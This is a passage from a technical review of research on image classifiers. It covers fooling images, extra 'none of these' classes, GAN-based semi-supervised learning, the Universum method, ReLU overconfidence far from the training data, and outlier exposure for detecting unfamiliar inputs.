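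So the network had mostly learned to recognise the generator's images, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude much the same. Some of the 45 rejections might be defensible, because a visitor may have bred something that isn't on ImageNet's list, and a smooth synthetic picture is not a photograph. But the new class was supposed to contain pictures that people can't recognise, and people could recognise these. Nguyen and colleagues report no test on unrecognisable images from a different source, such as the static they had evolved pixel by pixel. If the network had classified those as objects, that would have confirmed that it was recognising the generator's images.

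Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar limit with Gaussian noise. They trained a digit classifier until it made no errors on the noise, with no loss of accuracy on real digits. They don't say whether the target for noise was an extra class or a uniform label, and either would count as a success under their measure. When they then moved noise images a single step along the gradient, the images fooled the network again.

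Plain noise is easy to learn to reject because it has a greater length than real digits, where length is the square root of the sum of an image's squared pixel values. For 784 independent values from a standard bell curve, the length is almost always between 26 and 30. A digit with pixel values between 0 and 1 could reach 28 only if every pixel were fully white, and real digits are mostly blank. The network could therefore reject all the noise by length alone, but it seems to have learned something less dependable. A gradient step of 0.25 per pixel, the size Goodfellow and colleagues used on digits, would raise the noise's length only to about 29, so a network that relied on length would still reject it.

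Before this training, the network labelled 45.3% of the noise images it got wrong as 5s and none as 8s. Training on such images therefore mostly lowers the scores for the digits that noise resembles, and does little directly to lower the score for 8. An attacker can use a gradient step to target any class. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a network with no training on noise. The network never classified plain noise as "airplane", but a single step towards "airplane" succeeded 24.7% of the time. The average success rate over all ten classes was 75.3%, and an attacker who fails can draw new noise and try again.

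Training on noise did not significantly reduce the error on ordinary test digits either. This fits the two-feature example, since digits hardly vary in the directions that distinguish them from noise.

The extra class looks even narrower when the generator keeps changing. In *AdvFoolGen*, Ding, Thakur and Li trained a network to take a photograph and some noise and produce a distorted version of the photograph. The result keeps some of the original's colours and shapes, but the distortion is obvious, so it falls between an adversarial example and a fooling image. They trained the generator to produce images that a CIFAR-10 classifier would assign to the two classes it had scored as least likely.

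Because the right label for these images is unclear, Ding and colleagues retrained the classifier with three different ones:

- the class of the source photograph;
- one of ten new classes that mirrored the original ten, so that a distorted image from class 2 went into class 12;
- a single extra class for all of them.

With either of the first two labels, the classifier got only about 25% of held-out distorted images right, and its accuracy on real photographs fell significantly. With the single extra class, it got about 95% of the held-out distorted images right. The same images were much easier to learn with the extra class, which is a point in favour of using it as the label.

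Even so, between 27.3% and 58.1% of the generator's images still fooled the classifier trained with the extra class. Ding and colleagues attribute this to changes in the generator's output during its training. A classifier that has learned the images from one stage can fail on those from another. Adding images from more stages didn't solve the problem, because it lowered accuracy on both the distorted images and the photographs. The classifier had learned to recognize the generator's output at a particular stage more than to recognize images that don't show an object.

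The range may overstate the failure. Ding and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the classifier didn't put the image in the extra class, even if it correctly labeled a distorted cat "cat". They also trained on only 5,000 distorted images, alongside 50,000 photographs. However, they play down the drop in accuracy on ordinary test photographs, from 92.42% to 88.05%, by calling it slight. The error rate rose by more than half, from 7.58% to 11.95%.

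### Retraining only the final layer

In December 2025, Gupta and colleagues added a 1,001st class, for fooling images, to the three networks they had fooled, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The class had 10,000 training images and another 2,000 for validation, and they seem to have retrained a separate copy of each network for each attack. They froze every layer except the last, which they retrained for ten epochs (passes through the training data). By then each classifier had recovered its original validation accuracy.

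They then ran the attacks again. The pattern-generating attack had 2,000 queries per class both before and after retraining, and direct evolution of pixels had 50,000, far more than in the original experiment. They raised the limit for SPOOF, their own method of changing one random pixel value at a time, from 50,000 queries to 150,000 because confidence in its images was still rising at the old limit. The table gives the median confidence in the intended class before and after retraining.

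| Network | Pattern-generating networks | Direct evolution | SPOOF (three times the queries after retraining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% → 83.97% | 99.91% → 99.72% | 96.85% → 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 98.02% → 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% → 75.42% | 99.49% → 99.95% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Only one of the nine results shows real protection. Retraining made ResNet-50 much harder to fool by direct evolution, which succeeded on 35.4% of classes, down from 96.44%. ResNet-50 had also been the hardest of the three models to fool this way before retraining, at the same budget. Against the pattern-generating attack, its median confidence rose, while the share of classes it could be fooled on fell slightly, from 87.00% to 82.34%. ViT-B/16 gained almost nothing. Direct evolution and SPOOF both fooled it on every class before and after retraining.

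The SPOOF column is hard to interpret because the budget tripled. Gupta and colleagues say that retraining delayed the attack without stopping it, but the final medians can't show by how much. An attacker who can make 150,000 queries per class still succeeds, though a service that limits how often anyone can query it might benefit from the delay.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that this kind of retraining offers "no meaningful resilience". Their experiment supports that conclusion for the final layer, but it doesn't show what would happen if the whole network were retrained. The frozen layers turn each picture into a fixed list of features, and the final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those features plus a constant. The region of feature space where one class's score is highest is therefore always convex, which means that if two pictures fall into the extra class,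 so does any picture whose features lie on the straight line between them.

In the two-feature example, a final layer that rejects both (5, 0) and (−5, 0) must also reject the natural images, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If fooling images surround the photographs in feature space, no final layer can reject all of them and still accept the photographs, however many examples it trains on. Retraining the earlier layers can avoid this limit because it changes the features.

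AlexNet allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of retraining. Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network with 9,000 patterns in the extra class, and the median confidence on new patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer with 10,000 fooling images, and the median fell from 90.81% to 83.97% against the same type of attack, also run for 5,000 generations. The difference is large enough that freezing the earlier layers is the first explanation to consider, but it may not account for the entire difference, because the experiments also differed in training length and probably in how they sampled the patterns.

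Nobody seems to have repeated the test on ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 with all layers trainable. Such a test would also need attacks not used in training. AlexNet's drop to 11.7% was measured on images from the same generator that had supplied the extra class, and the PicBreeder pictures suggest that the network had learned to recognise that generator's style.

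## Generated images that mark the gaps between classes

An extra class can also help a classifier that will be used only on ordinary photographs. The two-feature example suggested that off-manifold images are most likely to raise test accuracy when labelled photographs are scarce. In 2016 researchers began filling an extra class with the output of a generator network for this purpose. They used the class only during training, so they measured success by test accuracy.

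### Few labels, many photographs

Labels are expensive because people have to supply them, while unlabelled photographs cost almost nothing. Semi-supervised learning uses a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one. Researchers test it by hiding most of the labels in a labelled collection, typically keeping 100 for MNIST, 4,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street.

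Unlabelled photographs show which parts of pixel space are dense with images and which are sparse, but not where one class ends and another begins. Most methods that use them therefore assume that decision boundaries run through sparse regions. This assumption is plausible when images of a class vary gradually and form a cluster, but it fails when two classes share a cluster, as two bird species might if they differ only in a wing stripe.

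Suppose each image is a single number. Images of class A fill the range from 0 to 6, images of class B fill the range from 8 to 10, and nothing lies between 6 and 8. Only two images have labels, an A at 1 and a B at 9. A classifier with its boundary at 5, halfway between the two labelled images, gets both right but misclassifies every A between 5 and 6. The unlabelled images show where the gap is, but the ordinary loss doesn't use them.

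### A class for generated images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, merged the discriminator and the classifier into one network with K outputs for the real classes and one for generated images. Odena (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed the same extra class in the same month.

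The loss has three parts, where p_{K+1} is the probability of "generated":

- For a labelled photograph of class y, it is −log(p_y / (1 − p_{K+1})), the usual penalty computed over the real classes only.
- For an unlabelled photograph, it is −log(1 − p_{K+1}), which is small if the network considers the photograph real, whatever its class.
- For a generated image, it is −log p_{K+1}.

With 100 labels, the classifier got an average of 93 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits wrong, against 96 for the best earlier method that Salimans and colleagues list. On SVHN the error fell from 16.61% to 8.11%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 19.58% to 18.63%, a drop smaller than the variation between runs. With only 20 labels on MNIST, the average rose to 1,677 errors.

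Unexpectedly, the less realistic digits produced the better classifier, and Salimans and colleagues could not explain why. Those digits, which were easy to recognise as fakes, came from a version called feature matching, in which the generator only had to match the average features of real images at a middle layer of the discriminator. In another version, the discriminator could compare the images in a batch with one another, which pushed the generator towards more varied output. Paid annotators told its digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

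### Why a perfect generator adds nothing

*Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation. The network predicts whether an image is real and, if so, which class it belongs to. The labelled part of the loss depends only on the class prediction, and the other two parts depend only on the prediction of whether the image is real.

Suppose the generator is perfect, so its images have exactly the same distribution as real ones. The best possible estimate of the probability that an image is real is then 50% for every image. A network flexible enough to represent any function can output this estimate while dividing the 50% among the classes in any way. A network that classifies every unlabelled image correctly therefore has the same loss as one that gets them all wrong, provided both are right about the labelled images, so minimizing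 the loss does not favour the better classifier.

### What images in the gap do

Dai and colleagues wanted a generator that produces images missing from the data. They defined these images in the feature space of the network's last hidden layer, where each class has a dense region. A complement generator produces images whose features fill the rest of a bounded, convex area around the dense regions.

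In the single-number example, one such image is enough to correct the boundary. Each class's score is a straight-line function of x, and the score for "generated" is fixed at zero, which loses no generality under softmax. Every real image should then have at least one class score above zero, and every generated image should have both below zero. Without generated images, the scores 5.5 − x for A and x − 4.5 for B meet these requirements, and the boundary stays at 5.

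With a generated image added at 7, B's score must be positive at 9 and negative at 7, so it rises with x and is also negative at 6. The real image at 6 must have a positive score, which can only be A's. By the same reasoning, A's score is negative at 8 and B's is positive. The scores therefore cross between 6 and 8, inside the gap, and every A and B is classified correctly.

The theorem extends this to many classes and dimensions. It assumes that the dense regions are separate, that each contains a labelled image and that the supply of generated images is unlimited. It also assumes that training has succeeded in three ways:

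1. The network classifies the labelled images correctly.
2. All K class scores are below zero for every generated image.
3. At least one class score is above zero for every unlabelled image.

The network therefore classifies every point in the dense regions correctly. Suppose it misclassifies a cat as a dog. Then the "dog" score must be positive for both that cat and a labelled dog. Because the final layer computes scores as weighted sums, the "dog" score is also positive at every point on the straight line between the two. But that line crosses the gap, where the generated images have forced the "dog" score to zero or below, so the misclassification cannot occur.

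The third condition is stricter than the loss. A network can classify an image as real even if each of ten classes scores just below zero, because their combined probability still exceeds that of "generated". Dai and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards confident choices among the classes on unlabelled images.

### What the experiments support

In practice, Dai and colleagues kept feature matching and added two terms to the generator's objective. The first term makes the generator's output more varied, so that it covers more of the gap. They tried one version that acts on the images and one that acts on their features. The second term penalises a generated image if a separate model, trained to estimate how probable an image is, scores it above a threshold. They usually set the threshold so that 90% of real images score higher.

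The table compares average test errors. All four methods used the same small network design on each dataset. The last column shows results for virtual adversarial training, a competing method that needs no generator.

| Dataset and labels | Feature matching, 2016 | Feature matching, rerun by Dai and colleagues | Their best version | Virtual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 93 errors | 85.0 errors | 79.5 errors | 136 errors |
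| SVHN, 1,000 | 8.11% | 6.83% | 4.25% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 18.63% | 16.14% | 14.41% | 14.87% |

The rerun, which used neither new term, accounts for about 59% of the total gain over the 2016 results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It differed from the original by adding noise to the discriminator's input and using a different form of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

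On photographs, most of the remaining improvement came from making the generated images more varied. On SVHN, a term that pushes the features of generated images apart cut the error from 6.83% to 4.63%, and adding the confidence term cut it further to 4.25%. On CIFAR-10, a version of the variety term that acts on the images themselves cut the error from 16.14% to 14.41%, but adding the confidence term raised it to 15.82%.

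Penalizing probable images most directly tests whether a generator should be "bad", but the evidence that it helps is weak. On MNIST the penalty reduced the average number of errors from 85.0 to 79.5, but the two results varied by 11.7 and 9.8 errors between runs. Dai and colleagues also report that stricter thresholds gave fewer errors, down to 77.7, but these differences are also no larger than the variation between runs. On SVHN the penalty lowered the error only from 4.25% to 4.19%. The generated house numbers already looked so unlike photographs that even the most probable one fell below the threshold, so the penalty applied to none of them. Dai and colleagues didn't try the penalty on CIFAR-10, where they expected the same result.

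The gains from variety fit the theory, because a generator that keeps producing similar images leaves parts of the gap between classes empty. But an ordinary GAN that aims for realistic images should also produce varied ones, so these gains don't show that the generated images have to be off the manifold.

### Whether the samples must surround the data

Generated images cannot feasibly fill the pixel space around the data. Even with only pure black and white pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible MNIST-sized images, a number with 237 digits. But the theorem concerns the last hidden layer, where the generated images cannot surround the data at all.

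Dai and colleagues prove that the features for which every class score is below zero form a convex set, so the limit on retraining only the final layer against fooling images applies here too. Their conditions can hold only if the earlier layers place the clusters of real images towards the outside of feature space and the generated images between them, even when the generated images surround the real ones in pixel space.

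*How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (Liu and Xiang, 2020) shows that the theorem holds without a complement generator. For each real image and each wrong class, one generated image is enough if its features lie on the line between that image and a labelled image of the wrong class. No generated image has to lie exactly on that line, however. If a class's score is negative for several generated images, it is negative for every weighted average of their features, so the line only has to pass through the region they enclose. In a space with d dimensions, d well-placed images can form a wall between two clusters. A layer with a few hundred features would need a few hundred such images, so placing them is harder than producing enough of them.

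### Whether trained generators behave as the theorem requires

Liu and Xiang also question the claim that good semi-supervised learning requires a bad generator. The argument against a perfect generator applies equally to any fixed generator, including a bad one. Wherever the generated images lie, a sufficiently flexible network can distinguish them from real images as well as possible and still divide the real classes arbitrarily.

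The objection is sound, and it shows how much the theorem depends on its assumptions. The theorem covers only images whose features lie in their own class's dense region. If a flexible network places the features of half the cat images among those of the dogs, the theorem doesn't cover those cat images, and the loss doesn't stop the network from placing them there. In practice, something else has to prevent this, such as the tendency of trained networks to give similar images similar features.

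Dai and colleagues built an ideal generator only in two dimensions, where they drew points uniformly from a box around four spiral arms and removed those that fell on the data. The resulting class boundaries were almost perfect. When they used feature matching on the same spirals, many generated points landed on the data and the rest scattered nearby. On real images, feature matching often produced the same few pictures repeatedly.

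Two of the conditions were checked on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Over 90% of test photographs had at least one class score above zero, and over 90% of generated images had all class scores below zero. This shows that the network could separate real images from generated ones, but not that the generated ones lay in the gaps between classes.

Liu and Xiang predict that the generator will come close to the real distribution without matching it. In their two-dimensional test, the trained generator did not fill the complement, but the classifier still found the right boundary. However, they assume the generator is trained against the full classification loss. Feature matching, the version that succeeded in 2016, doesn't train it that way, so their account doesn't explain that success.

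They also state that every separate cluster needs a labelled example. They gave one class two circular clusters and the other class one, then labelled points in only one of the first class's circles. The class assigned to the unlabelled circle changed between training runs. This may partly explain why Salimans and colleagues had so many errors with 20 labels on MNIST, since with two labelled examples per digit, some styles of writing probably had none.

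### Scrambled photographs as negatives

Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Data Augmentation*, made off-manifold images without training a generator to find them. They damaged real photographs in ways that preserve local detail but break the overall structure:

- cutting an image into four quarters and shuffling them;
- joining halves of two images;
- covering a patch with its average colour or with part of another image;
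- blending two images.

The only requirement is that no damaged image could also be a natural one. Noise meets this requirement, but Sinha and colleagues expected a model to learn little from it because it is so unlike photographs.

They tested this first in a GAN, where the discriminator had to reject both the generator's images and the damaged ones. They proved that, with unlimited data and flexible enough networks, adding the damaged images doesn't change the best generator. With limited data, it did affect the results. On CIFAR-10, using images with shuffled quarters improved the generator's FID from 18.64 to 12.61. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Noise left it at 18.72. Using mirror images as negatives raised it to 124.32, because a mirrored photograph is still a natural image.

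These figures measure image generation, though, and the evidence on classification is more modest. Sinha and colleagues trained a feature extractor without labels to give different photographs different features, and included the damaged images as additional images to tell apart. They then used labels to train a linear classifier on the features.

| Dataset | Accuracy without damaged images | Best of five kinds of damage |
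|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.20% | 92.26% (patch covered with its average colour) |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.63% | 70.17% (shuffled quarters) |
| ImageNet-100 | 69.41% | 70.01% (blended images) |

CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 each have 100 classes. Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and damage, so the effect is probably real, but the gain is only half a percentage point to one point, even when the best kind of damage is chosen for each dataset after seeing the results. The main experiments also don't test classification with few labels, where the theory about gaps would predict the largest gains.

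### Moving the boundary by altering photographs

Virtual adversarial training moves boundaries out of dense regions without an extra class. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) look for the small change to a photograph that most alters the network's output, then train the network to give the changed photograph the same output as the original. The network's current output takes the place of a label, so the method works on unlabelled photographs.

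In the example with one number, suppose there is an image every 0.5 from 0 to 6 and from 8 to 10, and each can move by up to 0.8. The loss penalises a boundary at 5 because several A images can move across it and change class. Only a boundary between 6.8 and 7.2 is out of reach of every image. A complement generator would put an image there labelled "generated", whereas this method extends each cluster's current label outwards, leaving only the middle of the gap for the boundary. If the images could move by more than 1, no boundary would be out of reach.

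Finding the worst change takes one more step than finding an ordinary adversarial example, because the difference between the two outputs and its gradient are both zero when the photograph hasn't changed. Miyato and colleagues start from a tiny random change, compute the gradient there and scale the result to the permitted size. Repeating the step two or four times brought no improvement.

The direction of the change matters. When Miyato and colleagues replaced the worst change with a random one of the same size, the error rose from 6.83% to 8.41% on SVHN and from 14.87% to 18.56% on CIFAR-10. The size also matters, since changes larger than the best setting made the classifier worse. On CIFAR-10, the best setting produced pictures that they describe as "on the verge of total corruption". Such pictures are probably off the manifold, though the experiment didn't measure this.

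The method also helps when every photograph has a label, which is direct evidence against discarding altered images to protect test accuracy. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the method reduced the error from 6.67% to 5.81%, while random changes reduced it to 6.30%. The method's advantage over random changes was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 3.69 when only 4,000 labels were used, although the two experiments used different networks.

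A larger network and a term rewarding confident predictions brought the error to 4.28% on SVHN and 13.15% on CIFAR-10. That nearly matches the best complement-style generator on SVHN and beats it on CIFAR-10, where the generator had the smaller network. Shifting and mirroring the training photographs, which produces natural images, cut the CIFAR-10 error further, to 10.55%. That reduction was larger than the difference between the two methods.

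### What replaced these methods

Most of the results above date from 2016 and 2017. According to *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the predominant approach now is to let the network label the unlabelled photographs itself and train only on the labels it is confident about, which requires no generator. The confidence threshold protects the network from learning its own mistakes, but most of the photographs it removes lie near class boundaries.

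Jiang and colleagues return some of those photographs to training with corrected labels that divide the probability among several classes. Accuracy rose by 12.80 percentage points on images near the boundaries, which are only part of the test set. This supports the idea that images near a boundary carry useful information, but these are natural images with real classes.

Newer generators have mostly been used to make realistic images of each class, which is the opposite of a complement generator's purpose. A diffusion model makes such images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. In *Diffusion Models and Semi-Supervised Learners Benefit Mutually with Few Labels* (2023), a classifier first labels all the photographs, a diffusion model then learns to generate images for each label, and the classifier trains again on the real and generated images together. This gave the best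 semi-supervised results on ImageNet at the time. The survey *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (2024) describes the results as highly competitive with as few as five labels per class.

That success shows that "good semi-supervised learning requires a bad generator" is false as a general rule. It is consistent with the argument about perfect generators, which applies only when all generated images go into one "generated" class. Here each image has the label of a real class, so a realistic image can add a useful training example.

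Three papers from 2025 reuse parts of the older idea for other purposes. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* adjusts a diffusion model to generate images close to a classifier's boundary, aiming for robust accuracy with less computation. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* adds uniformly random points as a class of anomalies, and *ScarceGAN* uses a complement generator to find rare classes in records collected over time. Nobody seems to have tested a diffusion model as a complement generator on the standard few-label image benchmarks.

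## Outside images labelled as undecided

The uniform label assigns the same probability to every class. With two classes, each gets 50%, which is the definition of the decision boundary, so a classifier that fits the label exactly has its boundary pass through the image. With K classes the requirement is stricter, because all K scores must be equal at that point.

The label also changes the scores differently from an extra class. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives a pattern 99% for "starfish" and spreads the rest evenly. The gradient for the starfish score is 0.99 − 0.001 = 0.989, and for each of the other 999 scores it is about −0.001. Training therefore lowers the starfish score and slightly raises the others until all are equal. The minimum loss is log K rather than zero, or 6.9 for 1,000 classes.

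Researchers have labelled outside images as undecided to lower a classifier's confidence away from its training data and to improve its accuracy on ordinary images. The oldest version of this method aimed to improve accuracy.

### The Universum

In *Inference with the Universum* (2006), Weston, Collobert and colleagues turned an idea of Vladimir Vapnik's into an algorithm. The Universum is a collection of examples that come from the same domain as the problem but belong to neither of its two classes. If the task is to tell 5s from 8s, the Universum could contain other digits or letters.

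They used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that computes one score, f(x) = w·x + b in the linear case, and goes by its sign. Among the boundaries that fit the data, it prefers one far from the examples on both sides. For each Universum example x*, Weston and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

max(0, |f(x*)| − ε)

The penalty is zero when the score is within ε of the boundary and grows steadily beyond that. Computing it is much like adding each Universum example twice, once with each label.

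Many classifiers can fit the same training examples. Vapnik grouped together those that label the training examples identically. A Universum example, which belongs to neither class, is a "contradiction" for a group if some of the group's classifiers put it in one class and some in the other. Vapnik proposed choosing the group with the most contradictions. The penalty approximates this rule because a small change to the classifier would move an example with a score near zero into the other class. Weston and colleagues left open whether the rule comes with a guarantee on the error rate.

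If a linear classifier has weights w and bias b, and the n Universum examples have mean zero and covariance matrix M, the squared penalties add up to n(wᵀMw + b²). The matrix M records how strongly the features vary and vary together. Training therefore shrinks the weights most in the directions in which the Universum examples vary most.

Weston and colleagues tested four Universums on MNIST 5s and 8s. The table shows the percentage of test digits misclassified.

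| Universum | 500 training digits | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Uniform random noise | 1.95 | 1.37 | 0.82 |
| Each pixel drawn from its own distribution in the training digits | 1.72 | 1.17 | 0.64 |
| The other eight digits | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Averages of a random 5 and a random 8 | 1.68 | 0.99 | 0.57 |

They included uniform noise as a control, expecting it to have no effect, and it had none. The formula suggests this is because uniform noise varies equally in every pixel, so in a linear classifier its penalty mostly repeats the penalty on large weights that every SVM already has.

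The averages are the kind of image that Baum and Lang's volunteers found hard to label. Here nobody had to label them, because the classifier was trained to keep every average near its decision boundary. With 3,000 training digits, the error fell by almost a third.

The benefit depended on which digit was used as the Universum. With 1,000 training digits, a Universum of 3s cut the error from 1.19% to 0.62%, while 7s cut it only to 1.08%. A 3 shares most of its strokes with both a 5 and an 8, so penalising confident outputs on 3s lowers the weight of strokes that don't distinguish 5s from 8s. With only 200 training digits, 6s helped most, and 2s and 7s made the classifier slightly worse. Weston and colleagues also tried news articles, where a Universum cut the error from 21.1% to 15.7% with 50 labelled articles and made no difference with 1,000.

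Chapelle, Agarwal and colleagues (2007), in *An Analysis of Inference with the Universum*, linked the method to an SVM that works in a projected subspace and so ignores certain directions. If a strict version of the penalty forces every Universum example to score exactly zero, the weights can have no component along the difference between any two of them, and the classifier has to use the remaining directions. The method should therefore help when the Universum varies in ways unrelated to the class, and do harm when the variation is related to it. Chapelle and colleagues also linked the method to Fisher discriminant analysis and oriented principal component analysis, two older methods that look for directions with a large useful signal and little unwanted variation.

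### Why ReLU networks become certain far away

The other use of the label, lowering confidence, has a theoretical obstacle. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common kind of network cannot stay undecided at a great distance. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The proof has four steps:

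1. A network of such units divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the score of class k is a linear function plus a constant, v_k·x + a_k.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray can't leave one and come back. Since there are finitely many, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
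3. In that last region, the score of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k. The class with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead of every other class at a rate proportional to α.
4. Softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches one.

The result holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have the same v_k in the final region. Such a match would be very unusual in a trained network.

So the uniform label cannot hold everywhere in an unbounded space. An extra "none of these" class could, in principle, because the theorem does not determine which class scores highest, and this one could do so in every direction.

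But Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. To test how much of the effect remains within those limits, they scaled up uniform noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range. Networks with ordinary training still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images on each of four datasets.

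### Training on the worst noise nearby

Hein and colleagues then trained networks to be undecided about noise. Noise images made up half of each training batch. They made these by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and restoring the contrast. On these images, the loss penalised the highest class probability, which is lowest when all classes are equally likely.

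In a second version, they searched near each noise image for the image that drew the most confident answer from the network, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 of the brightness range, then trained on the images they found. This applies the idea of adversarial training to noise. The table gives the average confidence of CIFAR-10 networks, for which a completely undecided answer has 10% confidence.

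| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

Training on plain noise lowered the network's confidence on plain noise, but a search could still find images that fooled it. Goodfellow and colleagues had found much the same with a single gradient step. Running the search during training removed most of this weakness. It also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, which the network had never trained on. Confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs did not change, so training a network to be less confident on noise doesn't make it less confident on photographs of unfamiliar objects.

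Worst-case noise is the nearest thing in these experiments to a fooling image, since a search produces high confidence in an image with no object. However, the test used the same noise and the same limit on the change as the training, with 200 search steps instead of 40. The multiplied noise is a more independent check. After training on worst-case noise, the share of multiplied-noise images with more than 95% confidence fell to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and to 3.4% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the network still classified 50.2% of them as digits with that much confidence. The median multiplier there was 49.8, which pushes about 98% of the pixel values to their maximum and makes the image almost entirely white.

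### Photographs teach more than noise

In the same month, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real photographs instead of the noise that Hein and colleagues had used. They trained an existing classifier for a few more epochs with two losses, the usual one on labelled images and, at half weight, the loss for a uniform target on outside images. For the CIFAR and SVHN classifiers, they took the outside images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and removed any that also appeared in CIFAR. They then tested how well the network rejected kinds of outside image it had not been trained on.

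The table gives the share of ordinary images that the classifier wrongly rejects when its confidence threshold is set to catch 95% of outside images, averaged over eight or nine test collections.

| Classifier | Before | After Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

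Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using training images with added noise as the outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and was no better at rejecting anything else. They give no figures for this, but the result agrees with what Hein and colleagues found for CIFAR-100 photographs.

Generated outliers did little better. Earlier work had trained a GAN to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. When Hendrycks and colleagues used that code on CIFAR-10, false rejections rose from 32.3% to 37.3%, though two broader measures of detection improved slightly. Continuing the training with real photographs reduced false rejections to 11.8%. The comparison slightly disadvantages the GAN because Hendrycks and colleagues kept its default settings, whereas its inventors had tuned it separately for each kind of test image.

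Learning in the other direction, from photographs to noise, worked much better. After exposure to photographs, the CIFAR-10 classifier's false rejections fell from 14.4% to 0.7% with Gaussian noise as the outside images, and from 47.6% to 0.5% with noise whose values were all at one of two extremes. But with the two-valued noise, the Tiny ImageNet classifier's false rejections fell only from 51.7% to 49.0%.

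Variety mattered more than quantity. A CIFAR-10 classifier improved as Hendrycks and colleagues raised the number of CIFAR-100 classes among its outliers from 10 to 30, but hardly improved after that. Cutting the Tiny Images collection to 50,000 pictures made almost no difference. The method failed when the outside images closely resembled the known classes. When a classifier of 365 kinds of scene was tested on 69 other kinds, false rejections stayed at 87%.

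They also tried an extra class and found it less effective than the uniform label, but again gave no figures. None of their test collections contained images found by searching for inputs that fool the network, so the results don't cover fooling images.

### Outlier training in 2025 and 2026

These results are nearly eight years old, and Outlier Exposure is now a standard point of comparison. For example, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares it on plant diseases with a classifier that has an explicit extra class. In this comparison, the uniform label has a practical advantage, because Outlier Exposure can continue training a finished classifier. The extra-class version has to start again from a network pretrained on ImageNet, since adding a new output to a finished classifier disrupts the features it has learned.

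Much recent work replaces the collected photographs with synthesised outliers. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists several recipes, such as mixing rotated copies of the training images. The best-known recipe, virtual outlier synthesis, makes no image at all. It fits a bell curve to each class's features inside the network and draws points from the thin outer parts of the curve. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) builds on this method, which also replaces the uniform label with a target for the energy:

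E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax gives equal probabilities whenever the scores are equal, so scores of (10, 10) and (0, 0) both match a uniform label. Their energies are −10.7 and −0.7, so training on energy can separate them. This training pushes outliers towards high energy and ordinary images towards low energy.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) returns to the idea of an extra class. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to replace familiar objects in street scenes with strange ones. A detector that learned these as one additional class also found real unknown objects. Realistic generated objects thus seem to transfer better than Nguyen and colleagues' patterns did, although finding an object in a street is a different task from classifying a whole picture.

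*BootOOD* (2025) synthesises outliers from the features of the training images instead of using collected ones, which it notes may not match the unfamiliar images a classifier is later given. It adds that having to accommodate a wide variety of outliers can lower accuracy on the known classes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the most serious criticism. It compares two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with Outlier Exposure and one without. Outlier Exposure improved rejection on most collections of unfamiliar objects, though not on MNIST digits. But it cut accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of the known classes taken or altered in unfamiliar ways. This drop follows from the training target, because a network trained to give uniform predictions on images unlike its training photographs will also be less confident about an ordinary truck in an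 unusual style. For a developer who expects such pictures, the lost accuracy may outweigh the better rejection.

### Attacks on outside photographs
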